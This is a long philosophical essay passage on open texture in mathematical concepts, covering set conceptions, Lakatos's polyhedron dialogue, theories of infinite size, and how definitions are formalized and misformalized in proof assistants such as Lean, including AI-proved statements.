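Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, gives a sharper criterion. He argues that a concept is open-textured exactly when people could change which sentences containing it are analytic, that is, true by virtue of meaning alone. He also argues that this is possible exactly when the concept's definition is not algebraic. An algebraic theory describes whatever satisfies its axioms, while a non-algebraic theory is about particular things that people already have in mind. Group theory is the standard example of an algebraic theory. Something is a group if and only if it satisfies the axioms, so there seems to be nothing left to decide. On this criterion, all empirical concepts are open-textured, and so are all mathematical concepts without an algebraic definition.

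This rests on the thought that a non-algebraic theory asserts that certain objects exist, and that such objects may always have features nobody has described. Zayton does not accept that algebraic theories make no such assertions. Vecht counts Peano arithmetic as algebraic, yet its axioms imply that there are infinitely many numbers, and even the group axioms require every group to have an identity element. Zayton thinks the difference lies in people's attitude to a theory. One person may study the Peano axioms as a description of the natural numbers, and another as a description of anything that fits them.

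Zayton mainly objects that Vecht treats the question of what could satisfy the axioms as settled. Conway's Groups suggest that it is not. They obey the axioms, but whether they are groups depends on whether a system must be a set to count as one. Vecht considers his result unfortunate for attempts to provide a foundation for mathematics. This is understandable if the foundational theory is supposed to describe the actual universe of sets and is therefore not algebraic.

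### Is "set" a closed concept?

In some ways, set theory keeps open texture out of modern mathematics. It gives mathematicians a shared language, limits the details they can add to a description, and restricts possible new cases to objects in the universe of sets. But this protection depends on how secure the concept of a set is.

Shapiro tests the concept with a collection of his favorite things, which includes his old running shoes, the number 17 and free speech. He then grows fond of the collection and adds it to itself. No set in ZFC is a member of itself, so this collection is not a ZFC set, but it is unclear whether the ordinary notion of a collection rules it out.

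Gödel distinguished two notions of set. On the first, a set consists of everything that has a given property. This leads to Bertrand Russell's paradox, since the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. On the second, the iterative notion, sets are formed in endless stages, starting with sets of some given objects, such as the integers, then sets of those sets, and so on. Every set contains only things from earlier stages, so no set contains itself and there is no set of all sets. Gödel thought mathematicians had only used the iterative notion, which had never led to a contradiction.

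*The concept of a set* (2009) argues that the iterative notion's image of building sets in stages is incoherent, because each stage requires the set of all subsets of what came before, and no process of construction yields that for an infinite set. A defender can reply that the stages are only a metaphor for how sets depend on their members, but then the metaphor cannot explain why no collection can contain itself.

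In 2021 the philosopher Luca Incurvati compared five conceptions of set, treating each as a way of filling in an everyday concept that has open texture. The five conceptions differ on basic matters.

| Conception | What forms a set | Is there a set of everything? | Can a set contain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Things available at an earlier stage | No | No |
| Naive | The things that meet any condition whatever | Yes | Yes |
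| Limitation of size | Any things, unless there are too many | No | Size alone does not rule it out |
| Stratified | The things that meet a condition whose variables fit into levels, with members one level below their sets | Yes | Yes |
| Graph | Whatever a diagram of dots and arrows can depict | No | Yes, as a dot with an arrow to itself |

Supporters of the naive conception accept Russell's contradiction and adopt a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The stratified conception comes from W. V. O. Quine and the graph conception from Peter Aczel. Incurvati concludes that the iterative conception is the best. Shapiro responds by asking what purpose it is best for.

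Shapiro describes three possible situations:

1. There was always a single, determinate notion of set. This seems to have been the view of Gödel and the philosopher George Boolos. Rival theories are then mistaken, or about something else.
2. The everyday notion is indeterminate, but several notions underlie it, each coherent and determinate. Incurvati's view is close to this.
3. The notion is indeterminate and no such notions underlie it. People can sharpen it in incompatible ways, and the results may still have open texture.

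The difference affects what counts as a good reason for an axiom. Michael Dummett complained that warning people they will run into a contradiction if they keep talking in a certain way wields "the big stick" without explaining anything. In the first two situations, someone who says that there is no set of all sets must explain why by appeal to the notion itself. In the third, mathematicians may choose their axioms as they choose between Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, and they have to justify the choice only if they want the theory for a particular purpose.

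Shapiro only tentatively proposes that *set* is or was open, and the evidence is mixed. The five worked-out conceptions show that people can develop the everyday notion in different directions, but not that ordinary use left them equally free to take each one. Gödel can reply that the sets of integers, real numbers and functions that most mathematicians need already fit the iterative notion. That makes a collection that is a member of itself a remote case, which most mathematicians never have to decide. But Waismann's definition of open texture is about remote cases, and his examples about gold are far stranger than this one.

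Undecided sentences also matter more in set theory than in arithmetic. Cantor's continuum hypothesis is that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired off either with the natural numbers or with all the real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the axioms of ZFC, if consistent, neither refute nor prove it. There is one universe of sets according to the Universe view, and the hypothesis is either true or false in it. According to the Multiverse view, there are many universes, and the hypothesis is true in some and false in others, so ZFC's failure to decide it reflects an indeterminacy in the concept *set*. Tanswell treats this dispute as a case for conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts. Shapiro sets undecided sentences aside, though he grants that they are related to his question.

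If set theory is to serve as a foundation, it should provide a copy of every legitimate mathematical structure. But it has no copy of its own universe, because no set contains all sets. Shapiro therefore prefers a potentialist theory, in which it is always possible for there to be more sets than there are. He suggests that all the mathematics done before ZFC would have fit in a stage of the hierarchy about four steps past the first infinite one. But once mathematicians accept such a domain, they can form the set of all its subsets and go beyond it. If he is right, mathematics has no fixed domain, and the group axioms can determine which structures are groups only among those that mathematicians have admitted so far.

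## Whether revising a definition refutes the old theorem or changes the subject

When mathematicians widen a definition, such as that of *polyhedron*, to include a new kind of object, a theorem that held for everything in the old class may fail for the new object. It is natural to call the theorem refuted, but one can object that the theorem about the old class is still true, and that the new object refutes only a different statement in the same words.

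Much of the disagreement about open texture depends on whether this objection is right. If every widening replaces one concept with another, each concept in the series may have been closed, and the history of the polyhedron is compatible with Waismann's claim that mathematics is exempt from open texture. But if people were still using the same concept when they began to count the picture frame as a polyhedron, the concept's rules had not settled every case in advance, so it was open.

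### The objection in Lakatos's dialogue

The objection runs as follows:

1. In Euler's time, *polyhedron* applied to convex solids and to some with dents, but not to solids with tunnels, cavities or ring-shaped faces.
2. Euler's conjecture was about the solids to which the word then applied.
3. V − E + F = 2 holds for all of those solids.
4. So the picture frame, for which V − E + F = 0, does not contradict the conjecture.

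Lakatos gives this argument to a pupil called Pi near the end of the dialogue. The class has been mocking Delta, the monster-barrer, for constantly changing his definition. Pi replies that Delta was trying to describe the same familiar solids all along, and that his critics were the ones who changed the concept. Delta had the bad luck to start from Legendre's definition, which covered far more than Legendre intended.

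Pi asks the class to imagine that the first definition had fitted the familiar solids exactly. Delta could then have kept it, and his critics would have had to invent longer and longer definitions. They might have begun with "complex polyhedra", made by joining ordinary ones along matching faces. So which side seems evasive depends partly on which definition happened to come first.

### Logical and heuristic counterexamples

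Another pupil, Theta, distinguishes two uses of a counterexample. Theta calls the cylinder a logical counterexample because it still contradicts the theorem after the class has restricted the theorem to simple polyhedra with simply connected faces. The picture frame isn't simple, so it no longer contradicts the theorem. Theta calls it a heuristic counterexample because it helps discovery by showing that the theorem leaves out many solids for which one would like a formula. Trying to include those solids led to the more general formula with tunnels and cavities.

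Pi goes further and claims that all the interesting counterexamples are heuristic. In the old language, the picture frame did not contradict even the original conjecture. People chose to adopt a language in which the frame counts as a polyhedron, and then needed a better theory to explain it. Correcting a simple mistake, such as a miscount that gave V − E + F = 1, would have required no change of language, but nobody would have learned much from it.

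Pi thus accepts the objection but denies that it matters, because he is interested in the growth of knowledge. This makes "refutation" a much weaker term than usual, since a heuristic counterexample does not show that anybody believed something false. In *What is Dialectical Philosophy of Mathematics?* (first given as a talk in 1999), the philosopher Brendan Larvor calls Lakatos's fallibilism "quite innocuous" without the vocabulary Lakatos took from Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting conjectures. Larvor points out that in formal logic a word must keep its meaning throughout an argument, or the argument commits the fallacy of equivocation. In what he calls dialectical argument, people improve the meaning as they go, as Plato's speakers do with *justice* in the *Republic*. He thinks mathematics needs both kinds of argument.

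The pupils disagree about what this process produces. Pi thinks the proofs of Euler's formula have replaced the old idea of a crystal-like solid with new ones, such as that of an object one can flatten after removing a face. Beta wants to keep the name *polyhedron* for a more general, improved concept. Theta answers that the concept is entirely new.

### Whether there was a definite older concept

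One can reply that the objection's first premise is false. If Shapiro is right that *polyhedron* had open texture, there was no definite narrower class for the old theorem to be about. The evidence for open texture is fairly good, since Legendre's definition admitted the frame and Kepler had accepted star polyhedra a century before Euler, although mathematicians then forgot about them. Pi can fairly say that nobody had the frame in mind, but failing to think of an object does not exclude it from a concept.

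The old theorem's formula still holds for every cube, pyramid and prism, and for all convex polyhedra, a class that mathematicians could define exactly. Only the general claim about "all polyhedra" was unsettled.

The other reply is that "same meaning" is too vague a phrase to decide the question. Shapiro and Roberts find this reply in a series of papers that Waismann published between 1949 and 1953. He asked whether the meaning of *time* changed when people learned to measure it with sandglasses and water clocks. Being measurable seems to be part of what the word means. But people talked about time before they had clocks, and no precise rules determined which of their uses were essential. Waismann concluded that to ask whether the meaning changed is "to operate with too blurred an expression".

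Waismann's best example comes from physics. Before 1905, people treated *simultaneous* as a relation between two events. Einstein showed that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another moving relative to the first. One can say that earlier speakers were mistaken about simultaneity, or that Einstein introduced a new concept under the old name. Earlier usage favors neither description, because speakers had never needed to mention the observer's motion. Waismann stressed that in 1905 the word had only one use, so Einstein cannot have made his discovery by studying how people spoke.

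Putnam reached a similar conclusion about logic. He had proposed changing the laws for *and* and *or* to suit quantum mechanics, and thought that no available notion of a change of meaning was fine enough to show whether this would change what the words mean. Quine concluded from such difficulties that sameness of meaning has no important place in science. Waismann was right not to go that far, because a blurred distinction still has clear cases. For example, someone who starts using *plus* to mean "times" has changed the subject.

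Shapiro applies Waismann's remark to mathematics. When a new case exposes open texture, mathematicians choose how to apply the word to it, and there may be no fact about whether their choice changed the word's meaning. This answers the objection, but it also weakens the claim that the old theorem was refuted. If it is indeterminate whether *polyhedron* kept its meaning, it is also indeterminate whether the picture frame is a counterexample to what Euler conjectured.

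### Two consistent ways to continue "same size"

Mathematicians have extended "same size" to infinite collections in two ways, one keeping Euclid's part-whole principle and the other using Cantor's test of one-to-one correspondence. The principle and the test agree about finite collections but not about infinite ones. Because both extensions have been worked out, "same size" is a better test than the polyhedron, where the wider concept may seem to have been bound to win.

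Euclid's principle that the whole is greater than the part makes the set of even numbers smaller than the set of natural numbers, but pairing each natural number n with 2n makes the two sets the same size, so anyone who accepts both ways of comparing size contradicts himself. This differs slightly from open texture as Waismann described it, because earlier use gives the new case two incompatible answers rather than none.

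Mancosu (2009), in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, traces how people handled such conflicts. In the ninth century, Thabit ibn Qurra held that there are twice as many numbers as even numbers, because one of every two consecutive numbers is even. Around 1220, Robert Grosseteste also held that some infinite collections are larger than others, and that there are more numbers than even numbers. Galileo concluded in 1638 that the words "equal", "greater" and "less" apply only to finite quantities, a restriction similar to limiting Euler's theorem to a safe class of solids. In the nineteenth century, Bernard Bolzano knew that one can pair off an infinite set with part of itself, but denied that this makes the two equal in number.

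Cantor chose one-to-one correspondence but did not call the other intuition false. He wrote that all the numbers together have more "reality" than the even ones, that both sets have the same cardinal number, and that the two ideas do not conflict if kept apart. Mancosu notes that Cantor did not suggest anyone could measure this greater "reality".

In a 1981 dissertation, Fred Katz developed a theory of size based on the part-whole principle. Vieri Benci, Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti later developed another, whose sizes they call numerosities. Finding the numerosity of a set of natural numbers begins with counting its members up to 1, up to 2, up to 3 and so on.

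| Numbers up to n | n = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Odd | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The count for the even numbers is below the count for all numbers in every column, so E has the smaller numerosity. Removing the number 1 from N lowers every count by 1, and the numerosity also drops by 1, whereas Cantor's cardinal number stays the same. Błaszczyk's *Galileo’s paradox and numerosities* gives a simplified version in which the numerosity of N is α and the numerosity of the set of squares is the integer part of √α. This matches the finite counts, since the number of squares up to n is the integer part of √n.

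The odd numbers are harder to compare with the even ones, because the odd count is larger by 1 when n is odd and the two counts are equal when n is even. The theory settles such cases with an ultrafilter, a rule that sorts sets of columns into large and small. Either a set or its complement is large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. No finite set is large. Two numerosities are equal if the counts agree in a large set of columns.

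If the even columns form a large set, there are equally many odd and even numbers, and the numerosity of N is even. If the odd columns do, there is one more odd number than even numbers, and the numerosity of N is odd. The older idea of size gives no reason to prefer either choice. Mancosu recalls Descartes's remark that only people who think their own minds infinite need to ask whether an infinite number is odd or even. The theory also requires a special kind of ultrafilter, and the axioms of ZFC do not determine whether one exists.

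These are reasons to prefer Cantor's theory for most purposes, but Gödel thought it was the only possible one. He argued that the number of objects in a collection should not change if one alters only their properties or their relations to each other, such as their colors or positions. Suppose that the members of A and B pair off. One could in principle alter each member of A until it was just like its partner in B. The two collections would then be indistinguishable, so they must already have had the same number of members. Mancosu denies that Cantor's choice was inevitable. Gödel stated his conclusion with most confidence for physical objects, which can be altered, unlike numbers. A supporter of the part-whole principle can also deny that size is always independent of such relations. For example, doubling every member of N gives E, which is a smaller collection on that principle.

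So it would be misleading to say that Cantor refuted Euclid's principle that the whole is greater than the part. He gave it up only for infinite collections, and everything Euclid proved about finite ones still stands. The difference between Cantor's theory and the theory of numerosities is how useful they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Numerosities*, numerosities obey the ordinary laws of arithmetic better than Cantor's numbers do and have applications in number theory and probability, but how fruitful they will be is a further question.

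Once one way of extending a concept has become standard, historians can easily read it back into earlier work. Bolzano had argued that higher powers are infinitely rarer than lower ones, reasoning from how many of them there are up to some large number. In a letter of 1848 he withdrew the argument because it passed without justification from finitely many numbers to all of them. The historian Jan Berg took this to mean that Bolzano had accepted one-to-one correspondence, but Mancosu finds that implausible, at least for Bolzano's work on infinite sets in geometry. Mancosu complains that historians praise or blame earlier authors according to whether they anticipated Cantor. Lakatos had made a similar complaint about historians of the polyhedron. He observed that after a concept has stretched, the old proposition looks like such an elementary mistake that respectful historians cannot believe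 a great mathematician made it.

### Fruitful and vexatious stretching

If mathematicians may widen a concept without regard to its earlier meaning, they can refute any theorem. In the dialogue, the skeptic Kappa says that every statement is true if one reads its words narrowly enough and false if one reads them widely enough. Challenged to refute 2 + 2 = 4, he packs two two-pound articles in a one-pound box and gets five pounds. He says the correct theorem is that 2 + 2 = 4 for "weightless" addition. Another pupil protests that Kappa will soon be reading *all* as *no*.

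Pi had tried to limit such cases by calling a counterexample theoretical if it can be explained by extending the proof, and a freak if it can't. The picture frame is theoretical, because one can build it by gluing blocks together and track how the count changes. The cylinder is a freak, because a proof that starts from vertices will never reach a solid that has none. But Cayley and Listing arrived at new theories by taking freaks like the cylinder seriously, so the test cannot be a rule for what to ignore.

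Currie wants to distinguish mathematically interesting stretching from stretching that is merely vexatious. His best suggestion is that interesting stretching leads to significant growth, such as interesting new conjectures, but he admits that this is hardly satisfactory. The criterion is circular, and people can apply it only after seeing what the stretching led to. It does fit the cases, though, since uniform convergence and Cantor's cardinal numbers led to large bodies of work, while nobody has found a use for "weightless" addition.

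### Holding the logical words fixed

Theta answers Kappa by letting critics reinterpret only some of a theorem's words. Bolzano had proposed something similar in the 1830s, when he defined a statement as logically true with respect to certain words if no reinterpretation of those words makes it false. If the fixed words are the logical ones, such as *all*, *not* and *and*, critics may stretch the rest as far as they like.

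One example is the theorem that if any two points lie on exactly one line, then two different lines never share more than one point. The proof is that if they shared two, those points would lie on two lines. With people for points and committees for lines, as before, the theorem becomes that if any two people sit together on exactly one committee, then two different committees never share more than one member. This is also true, and no other reading will make the theorem false, because the proof never used the meaning of *point* or *line*.

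The theorem is safe because it is no longer about points and lines in particular. As Theta puts it, the meaning of the words open to stretching passes to the fixed words and the form of the sentence. Whether two light rays ever cross twice remains open until somebody shows that light rays satisfy the condition. For theorems of this kind, the change-of-subject objection therefore has a clear answer. If a new object meets the stated conditions, the theorem holds for it, and otherwise the theorem does not apply to it. But this answer depends on removing the original subject, so people who cared about solids or light still have to ask whether the conditions describe them.

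The meanings of logical words have also changed. In older logic, "all the diagonals of this face cut it in two" implied that the face has diagonals. In modern logic, the sentence is true of a face with none, so a critic who stretched the word *all* in this way could say that the cylinder met the condition about diagonals. Lakatos reports that logicians had largely agreed on a short list of logical words by the 1930s, although the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who used such a list to define logical consequence, wondered whether the division between logical and other words was arbitrary.

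### What a formal proof is reliable about

Lakatos dealt with formal proofs more directly in *What does a mathematical proof prove?*, an essay his editors published in 1978. He distinguished three kinds of proof. A pre-formal proof, such as Cauchy's, is an argument about a familiar subject, made before anyone has fixed the axioms and rules. A formal proof is a sequence of formulas that one can check mechanically against stated rules. A post-formal proof is an informal argument about a formal system, such as Gödel's proof that certain systems leave some sentences undecided.

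Lakatos thought that pre-formal and post-formal proofs are always open to possibilities nobody has considered. He accepted that formal proofs are completely reliable, but said it is less certain what they are reliable about. He also denied that a pre-formal proof is just a formal one with gaps. In a passage that Currie quotes, he compared that idea to the mistake of early educators who thought of a child as a miniature adult.

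The book version of Lakatos's dialogue appeared in 1976, two years after his death, with notes by its editors, John Worrall and Elie Zahar, that correct some of its more skeptical passages. They distinguished two goals of mathematical rigor, which are to have axioms that are certainly true and to have proofs that never lead from true axioms to a false theorem. They thought the first had proved unattainable but that modern logic had achieved the second, and they saw no serious sense in which formal proofs are fallible. Currie reports another note, in which they point out that stretching a theorem's descriptive terms cannot make its proof invalid. He agrees but thinks this was not Lakatos's concern. On his reading, heuristic counterexamples never threatened a proof's validity, and the question was how long to go on caring about them.

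The mathematicians Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh objected in a 1981 book that the editors had confused mathematics with its representation in formal logic. Mathematicians hardly ever wrote formal proofs, they argued, so the reliability of such proofs did not make ordinary ones infallible. This reply is weaker now that computers check many formal proofs. The logician Solomon Feferman had defended formal logic on different grounds in a 1978 lecture, arguing that it explains the structure of established mathematics, while Lakatos's account of discovery does not. He also argued that the method of proofs and refutations fits only a limited part of mathematics.

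The editors are right about inference. But they conceded that people can make mistakes when translating informal mathematics into a formal system, and Lakatos's doubt still applies there. A later chapter of the book discusses a proof by Henri Poincaré that translates the theorem about polyhedra into algebra. The pupils ask whether the algebraic terms mean the same as the geometrical ones, and according to Currie, the chapter does not really answer them.

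Lakatos later proposed a test for formal theories that are meant to capture informal ones. He called an informally established result a heuristic falsifier of the formal theory if it contradicts one of the theory's theorems. For example, if first-order Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that it remains consistent when we add the false axiom that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the original axioms. The extended system contains no formal contradiction, but it is wrong about the numbers it was supposed to describe.

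The test works here because people agree on what the natural numbers are. It is much less useful where the informal theory is in doubt. Currie cites Lakatos's example of set theory, where some people argued that once the paradoxes had destroyed the naive theory, no informal facts about sets remained for a formal theory to contradict.

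## Definitions inside proof assistants

Lakatos's question of what formal proofs are reliable about has become a practical one for users of proof assistants. Programs of this kind, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Mizar, check every step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, a small component called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel does not compare that statement with the informal one somebody meant to prove. That comparison depends on the definitions, which people still have to judge.

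People revise formal definitions for three reasons. A definition may not match what its author meant, or it may be correct but inconvenient to work with. The third reason, and the only one that can be evidence of open texture, is that somebody needs an answer about a case that the earlier use of the concept left unsettled.

### Euler's formula under three definitions

Several people have proved Euler's formula with a proof assistant, but their theorems are about different objects. John Harrison's proof in HOL Light is about convex polytopes. A convex polytope is the smallest convex set that contains some finite collection of points, as a cube is for its eight corners. This definition excludes every solid with a tunnel, a cavity or a dent. It also excludes cylinders, which are convex but have infinitely many corners, because every point on the two rims counts as one. Harrison's theorem is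 an exact version of the old restriction of the formula to convex solids.

In 2008 Jesse Alama proved a more general version in Mizar, following Poincaré's algebraic proof as Lakatos had presented it. Alama's 2009 thesis is titled *Formal Proofs and Refutations*. This version defines a polyhedron as lists of vertices, edges and faces with incidence matrices, rather than as a solid. The matrices are tables of zeros and ones that record which vertices belong to which edges and which edges belong to which faces. A set of edges is closed if an even number of them meet at every vertex. The theorem requires every closed set of edges to be the boundary of some set of faces, and it sets similar conditions for vertices and faces.

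Kepler's urchin fails this test. It has 30 edges and 12 vertices, so it has 30 − 12 + 1 = 19 independent closed sets of edges. Its 12 faces have only 11 independent boundaries, because the boundary of all 12 together is empty. The great stellated dodecahedron has 20 vertices, which makes both numbers 11. It passes, although none of the older proofs that Lakatos compared covers it.

Georges Gonthier, in the Rocq proof of the four-color theorem, and Jean-François Dufourd, in a 2008 proof of Euler's formula, used hypermaps. In the simplest case, one cuts each edge into two halves, called darts. Three rules give the next dart around an edge, around a vertex and around a face, and each cycle of darts under one of these rules is an edge, a vertex or a face. Gonthier calls a map planar if

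V + E + F = D + 2C,

where D is the number of darts and C the number of connected pieces. Since D = 2E, this says that V − E + F = 2C. Gonthier thus put Euler's formula into the definition, as Baltzer had done in 1860. Unlike Baltzer, Gonthier also proved that the definition agrees with an independent one. A map satisfies the formula exactly when it obeys a discrete version of the theorem that a closed curve in the plane separates an inside from an outside.

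The table applies the three definitions to Lakatos's counterexamples.

| Solid | Harrison | Alama | Gonthier and Dufourd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cavity | Not convex | Excluded, because each surface is closed by itself | Planar map in two pieces, with 4 = 2 · 2 |
| Picture frame | Not convex | Excluded, because some loops of edges bound no set of faces | A map, but not planar |
| Tetrahedra sharing an edge | Not convex | Excluded, because each tetrahedron is closed by itself | Not a map unless one splits the shared edge |
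| Urchin | Not convex | Excluded, because 19 is more than 11 | A map, but not planar |
| Crested cube | Not convex | Excluded, because no edge connects the small cube to the large one | Planar map in two pieces, once the ring counts as two faces |
| Cylinder | Not the hull of finitely many points | Excluded, because it has no vertices | Not a map, because its edges have no ends to cut between |

Each definition gives a definite result for all six solids, as Shapiro and Roberts would expect, but the results differ. The cube with a cavity is an exception to the formula for Harrison and Alama but an ordinary case as a hypermap. Hypermaps also have no ring-shaped faces, so anyone who represents the crested cube as a hypermap must adjust it much as Matthiessen did. Checking proofs with the kernel can't settle which definition to use, because each theorem is correct about its own objects.

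### Three definitions of a scheme

A concept can go through several formal definitions without any counterexample. In *Schemes in Lean*, Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues (2021) describe how they defined schemes three times. Schemes are the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. Alexander Grothendieck introduced them in the 1960s, gluing them together from pieces that each come from a ring, a system with addition and multiplication like the whole numbers.

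The trouble began with localization, which means enlarging a ring so that one can divide by chosen elements. If we allow division by 2 in the whole numbers, we get the fractions with denominators 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If we allow division by 4 instead, we get the same fractions, since 1/2 = 2/4. But Buzzard and two undergraduates constructed each ring from pairs of a numerator and a permitted denominator. The permitted denominators are powers of 2 in one ring and powers of 4 in the other, so the two rings are not equal in Lean. Mathematicians call such rings "canonically" isomorphic, usually without defining the word, and treat them as the same. The same problem arises when we compare allowing division by 2 and then by 3 with allowing division by 6. One line in a standard reference work on algebraic geometry became several hundred lines of Lean, largely because of such identifications.

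For the second version, the team replaced the particular construction with a test that any suitable ring can pass. Neil Strickland proposed the conditions:

1. Every chosen element has an inverse in the new ring.
2. Every element of the new ring is a fraction whose numerator comes from the old ring and whose denominator is a chosen element.
3. An element of the old ring becomes 0 in the new one exactly when its product with some chosen element is already 0.

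Both versions of the fractions above pass, so nobody has to show that one equals the other. This shortened the code by hundreds of lines. The third version used general definitions from category theory, so the team no longer had to prove results separately for sets and rings. That version entered Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

All three definitions are mathematically equivalent to the textbook one. The team revised them for convenience, without changing which objects count as schemes. Experienced users value such changes. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) list making concepts more elegant and better suited to a purpose among the pleasures of formalizing by hand.

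### Why 1/0 is 0 in Lean

In Lean, a function must have a value for every input of the right type. Division of real numbers therefore needs a value for 1/0, which by convention is 0. By similar conventions, √−1 = 0 for real square roots, and 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. No contradiction follows, because the theorem that (a/b) · b = a requires b to be nonzero.

Mathematicians had already agreed that 1/0 has no value, so Lean's developers were not deciding an unsettled case when they set it to 0. They replaced division with a different function that agrees with it wherever division is defined. This is simpler than requiring every fraction to come with a proof that its denominator is not 0.

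This convenience can also make a formula look right but mean something else. For natural numbers in Lean, (a − b) + b = a is false when a is 2 and b is 3, because 2 − 3 is 0 and the left side is therefore 3. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found several benchmark problems in which subtraction had changed the meaning this way without anyone noticing.

### How to tell whether a definition is right

A misformalization is a formal statement that is well-formed, and perhaps provable, but does not say what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a simple example. The statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

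One way to catch such errors is to prove something that should follow from the definition. Computer scientists were skeptical of the first Lean definition of a scheme because nobody had tested it. The team responded by proving that affine schemes, the pieces that are glued together to form schemes, are themselves schemes. *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (2021) uses the same theorem as the benchmark for a definition of schemes in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

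The Liquid Tensor Experiment, led by Johan Commelin with contributions from Adam Topaz, faced the problem on a larger scale. In 2022, the team finished checking a difficult theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in Lean. Few readers could inspect every definition behind the final statement, so the team added a folder of examples proving that the main concepts behave as expected. The strength of this evidence depends on the concept. A proof that the formal real numbers are a complete ordered field shows that their definition is correct, because all complete ordered fields have the same structure. For most definitions, proving a few expected consequences rules out only some errors.

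The proof of the main theorem can also be evidence about its definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. Xena reports that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that the best evidence for their correctness is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a definition of one of the exceptional groups were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof would not expose a definition that was too broad, since adding wrong groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove.

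### How common misformalizations are

The most careful count of errors in formal statements comes from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months they wrote Lean versions, without proofs, of the main theorems of 50 recent *Annals* papers. They then had AI models search for errors three times and checked the findings themselves. Experts on the team had already reviewed all 50 statements, but the search found mistakes in 11 of them (22 percent), which the team corrected before release. The rate may not apply elsewhere, because the sample favored theorems that were easy to state. The team rated 40 of the 207 papers published in the period as easiest to state, and 36 of the 50 statements came from those 40.

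In another 7 cases the published theorem was false as written, mostly for trivial reasons. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1. Another, about polynomials, fails for a polynomial with no variables. These cases resemble the cylinder, which met the condition on diagonals trivially, but here the written definitions settled the case, and the repair was to state a condition that the proof already needed.

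Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Many warnings are false alarms and several of the collections overlap, so these figures are not error rates. They also corrected 20 statements with proven defects. Two AI provers had solved none of the original versions, but after correction one solved 3 and the other 2.

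*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large public collection of problems in Lean, run by Google DeepMind, and classifies 291 misformalizations that contributors had fixed. At least 83 percent were translation errors, in which the informal statement was accurate and explicit but the formal one did not match it. By October 2026 Browning and colleagues counted 511 fixes in a collection of 3,604 statements. Nobody knows how many errors remain, but the risk varies with the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes the risk as relatively low for conjectures about integer sequences, which need only whole numbers and elementary operations. By contrast, Xena mentions a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

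### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement of Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem starts with several whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these bases, with no power of the same base used twice. Each base d must be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1) must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

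If 1 counts as a power of each base, the proof is short. In increasing order, the powers in this example begin 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9. By Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of terms from this list if no term exceeds the total of the earlier ones by more than 1. For each base d, the powers below the next term x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The powers of all the bases together therefore add up to at least x − 1, so the criterion holds. If 1 does not count, the list starts with 3 and the criterion fails at once. This version of the question is harder and also requires that the bases have no common factor.

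The restriction was missing from Erdős's own 1997 statements of the problem, so its absence was not Aristotle's mistake. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explained in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős had asked both questions. The harder one appears in a 1996 paper with three coauthors, and the easier one in two problem collections of 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have written the problem down wrongly in the collections, but called this speculation. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis.

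Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization, judging it by what Erdős probably intended, while Bloom, going by what Erdős wrote, called the result a correct formalization of a question Erdős asked. *Formal Conjectures* has a category for informal statements that are not as intended, and if Bloom's guess is right, the problem belongs there. The formal statement itself originally contained one mistake, an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

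### AI-written proofs in 2026

The same questions arose on a larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model. According to Xena, about 45 percent came with some Lean code. Of 290 theorems with such code, about 38 (13 percent) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, so the 13 percent is not a rate of misformalization. It does show that knowing a paper has checked code is not enough to know what was checked. Avigad and colleagues add that many of the release's informal and formal versions differ in subtle or significant ways.

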